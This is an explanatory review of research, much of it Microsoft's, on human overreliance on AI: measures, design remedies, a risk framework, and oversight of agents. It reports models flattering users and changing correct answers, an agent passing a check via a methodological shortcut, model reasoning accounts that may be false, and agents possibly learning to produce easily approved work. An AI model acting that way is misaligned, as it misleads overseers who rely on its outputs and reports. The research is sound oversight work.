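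Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, reviewed about 60 papers from several fields. They define overreliance as people accepting incorrect output, regardless of how they feel about the system. Someone who distrusts a system but approves its mistakes to meet a deadline is therefore overrelying on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, also distinguish trust, a state of mind, from reliance, an action.

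Policymakers and companies often respond to the risks of AI by calling for human oversight. Passi and Vorvoreanu point out that this makes users "the last line of defense against AI failures." If users tend to accept errors, adding a human reviewer may do little to stop those errors. Errors that users miss can also make them lose trust in a system, and they may then ignore it when it is right.

The review covers the causes of overreliance, how it happens, how to measure it and how to reduce it. According to Microsoft's later guidance, users are more prone to overreliance when they know little about AI, have little expertise in the subject, face an unfamiliar task or have high trust in AI generally. Researchers also often cite automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's answer if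 they see it before forming their own.

Passi and Vorvoreanu advised designers to teach users the basics of how an AI feature works, tell them at the start that overreliance is common, and prompt them to reflect on their own thinking. They also recommended monitoring overreliance after release, because trust changes over time.

### Long, fluent answers

Most experiments on AI advice from around 2020 used models that gave a single label or score, whereas ChatGPT and similar systems produce whole emails, programs and travel plans. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024) reviewed about 50 papers on what this changes. Shipi Dhanorkar was a user researcher on the same team.

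Long output takes effort to check, and people often treat its fluency, length and speed as signs that it is accurate. Asking the model again is also unreliable, because the same request can produce a different answer and a model may change a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" In the review's example, a model gives the correct location of the Taj Mahal, then apologizes and changes it to Australia. Models also tend to agree with the user. In one study, more than 90% of their answers to philosophical questions matched the views users described when introducing themselves.

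Passi and colleagues define appropriate reliance as accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. People fall into underreliance, the opposite error to overreliance, when they overrate themselves or underrate the system. Two percentages describe how well someone does:

correct AI reliance = correct outputs accepted ÷ all correct outputs

correct self-reliance = incorrect outputs rejected ÷ all incorrect outputs

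A warning can improve one of these and worsen the other. The table shows an invented case in which a user judges 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 76 | 60 |
| Correct outputs rejected (underreliance) | 4 | 20 |
| Incorrect outputs accepted (overreliance) | 14 | 6 |
| Incorrect outputs rejected | 6 | 14 |
| Good decisions in total | 82 | 74 |

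The warning more than halves overreliance, but it prevents only eight bad acceptances while causing 16 needless rejections, so the user makes eight fewer good decisions overall. It is therefore worth having only if a bad acceptance is more than twice as harmful as a needless rejection, which may well be true for a drug dose but probably isn't for a restaurant tip.

The percentages also make sense only if each output is simply right or wrong, but an email draft can be partly right. For generative AI, Passi and colleagues therefore prefer a standard from Fok and Weld (2023) that judges a decision by what the user could expect at the time. If a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for the person to accept the AI's answer when unsure, even if that answer turns out to be wrong. This standard is fairer to users, but it works only if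 they know how good the AI is at the task, and the review gives many reasons to think they don't.

Reliance is also hard to measure because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, a user who accepts an answer may have reached the same answer alone. Some researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first and count how often they switch.

### Remedies with some evidence

Passi and colleagues found the most support for explanations that make an answer easier to check. If a model's answer is only that a maze has a way through, the user has to solve the maze to verify it, but if the model draws the path, the user can check the answer at a glance. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022), people found 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries when they also saw the model's criticism of its own work. Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave some users background facts that helped them check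 an answer. These users agreed with 47% of incorrect answers, compared with 61% for users without the facts. The facts also made people more confident in their own judgment, even when the facts were wrong.

Another remedy is to show users when the model is uncertain. Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) highlighted the parts of an answer that the model had assigned a low probability, which more than doubled users' accuracy in researching cars. But when Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) highlighted low-probability code, programmers did no better than with no highlights. They did benefit from highlights on code they would probably need to edit. Answers can also include expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but…", which reduce overreliance without eliminating it. However, the confidence expressed in models' answers often does not match their accuracy.

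The review also recommends cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt users' routines and make them think. For example, if an AI claims that technology stocks bring the highest returns, the screen might show a question about when they would not. Such questions take time and effort, and can cause underreliance. There is also less evidence for forcing functions than the review's layout suggests, because it lists the experiment on self-criticism under both forcing functions and explanations.

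### A procedure for product teams

In 2025 Vorvoreanu and colleagues, who included Passi and Dhanorkar, reported what they had learned from their own work on the problem. They set three goals for designers:

1. Give users a realistic idea of what the system can do and how it works.
2. Signal to users when they should check its output.
3. Make checking easy.

Each goal addresses a barrier that Vorvoreanu's team had seen in its research. In a September 2024 talk, *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, Vorvoreanu explained that even advanced users mostly thought of generative AI as a kind of web search. People were also reluctant to check its output, and found it hard when they tried. Products usually support their answers with citations, as a research paper does, which can make an answer look more rigorous than it is.

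Passi, Dhanorkar, Vorvoreanu and Ruth Kikin-Gil turned the three goals into a procedure, published as Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*. It covers products whose output draws on a reliable source, such as a company database. A product team first assesses the risk by considering what mistakes the AI makes, how often, and how hard they are to spot. Rare mistakes may be the hardest to notice. The team then considers what happens if users accept the mistakes and which users are most at risk. In discussing differences between users, the framework cites the robot experiment, in which people with and without AI training showed an unwarranted faith in numbers. The team also imagines the news headline that would follow a serious failure. Next, it chooses design changes for each goal and tests them with users.

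A hypothetical AI feature reads a company's supplier contracts and lists the last day on which it can cancel each one. The most likely serious mistake is that the AI misses a later amendment and reports the date in the original contract. If nobody notices, the company pays for another year, and the headline might be "Firm Pays Millions for Software It Had Stopped Using." New employees are most at risk of missing the mistake because they don't know which contracts have changed.

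For the first goal, the team could explain on first use that the AI writes its own summary and may miss amendments. For the second, it could flag only contracts with several documents on file, since users would soon ignore a flag on every contract. For the third, a click on the date could open the clause it came from. But a user who clicks and sees the same date in the original contract may feel sure of it and never look for the amendment. A test should therefore include contracts whose amendments the AI missed, and measure how many wrong dates users accept, how many correct ones they reject and how long they take.

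Microsoft warns in the framework that explanations can increase trust even when they are wrong, and that the mere presence of sources can make people trust an answer more. The framework does not treat overreliance as a solved problem, and it tells teams to rely on evidence from user research.

### What Microsoft did with the advice

Most of what is known about how Microsoft's products use this work comes from the company. In the 2024 talk, Vorvoreanu described leading a group of researchers and product builders from across Microsoft who were working on reliance on generative AI and on Copilot, its AI assistant. Vorvoreanu criticized the "warning sticker" in most products, a notice that AI content might be incorrect. People seemed to have learned this, but the notice did not tell them that an answer might also be incomplete. The talk included no figures and no example of a Copilot feature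 that had changed because of the group's work. In 2025 Vorvoreanu and colleagues wrote that they had used the process behind the framework "in various products."

These statements show that the research reached people who build products, but not that users of those products now catch more errors. Microsoft sells the products and has a good commercial reason to reduce overreliance, since people who are harmed by trusting Copilot's mistakes may stop using it. It has less reason to adopt a remedy that makes people use Copilot less, even if they would make better decisions. The reports discuss underreliance and remedies that fail, so they don't read like advertising, but a company's account of its own products can't replace an outside test.

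### Later experiments

The framework groups explanations and sources together as aids to checking. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested them separately. They first watched people think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions, then ran a controlled experiment with 308 participants. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. Sources and self-contradictory explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers.

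The experiment supports Microsoft's warning about explanations, but its results are more favorable to sources than one would expect from the framework. Designers could point out existing contradictions, though they can hardly add them on purpose. The experiment is separate from Passi's reports but not independent of Microsoft, since two of its five authors worked at Microsoft Research.

*To rely or not to rely?* (2025) is a harder test of the approach. The researchers tried three ways of presenting a language model's advice, each designed to improve people's reliance on it. The experiment involved 400 people and two difficult tasks: logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimating numbers from images. Participants answered first alone and then with the advice. Overreliance fell, so the designs would have looked successful by that measure alone, but appropriate reliance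 generally did not improve. This is the danger shown in the table above, that people who become warier of all advice reject more of the good advice along with the bad.

Both experiments used questions with known answers, which are easy to score but unlike much everyday use. People often go back and forth with a chatbot to revise a text or a plan, and may never face a clear choice between accepting and rejecting an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues give this as a main reason why the older measures don't fit language models.

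### When the AI acts by itself

AI agents make checking even harder because they can take many steps before a user sees a result. The framework already rates the risk as higher when an AI can act before the user can review what it will do. In 2026, Passi published three works on how people oversee agents.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve used agents every day. The developers described setting limits in advance, planning with the agent and reviewing its code afterward, but they rarely watched it work. Many gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so there was little to watch.

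Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to make a change as small as a new font size. If they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they had to review everything again because it might have changed other parts of the code. So they took shortcuts. Some assumed the agent had followed its plan and judged its work by how good the plan looked, and some treated code that passed its tests as correct.

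These shortcuts make overreliance more likely, but they can be reasonable when a mistake would do little harm. One developer approved every line of code in a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews cannot show whether the developers judged the stakes well, because nobody counted the errors they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

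In their fieldwork at the biology laboratory, Passi and Singh found a case that challenges the definition of appropriate reliance. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group, but it used one fly as a proxy for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." By the usual definition, a scientist who accepted this output would have relied on the agent appropriately because the output was correct, even though the same method could easily give a wrong answer with other flies.

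To catch this, someone has to look at how the agent worked, which can take a long time. In one example Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They want developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and employers to give reviewers enough time and the authority to stop an agent.

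They also warn against relying on a model's own account of its reasoning, which may be incomplete or false. In 2024, Passi and his co-authors had recommended showing users this account to help them follow the model's analysis. The newer advice is safer, because an account that does not match what the agent did could hide a shortcut like the one with the flies.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who approve an agent's requests all day get tired and pay less attention, and those who stop doing a task gradually lose the skill they need to judge it. If companies then train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct. The argument builds on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation leaves human operators out of practice for emergencies when they must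 take over.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a complicated plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The difference is real, but the evidence for lasting harm is still limited. The paper presents no new experiment, and some of its evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own boredom and a study of brain activity during essay writing, a different task from supervising an agent.

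Among their remedies, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, and regularly do the work without AI. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. An employer that did this for months could find out whether reviewers really get worse. The authors acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.
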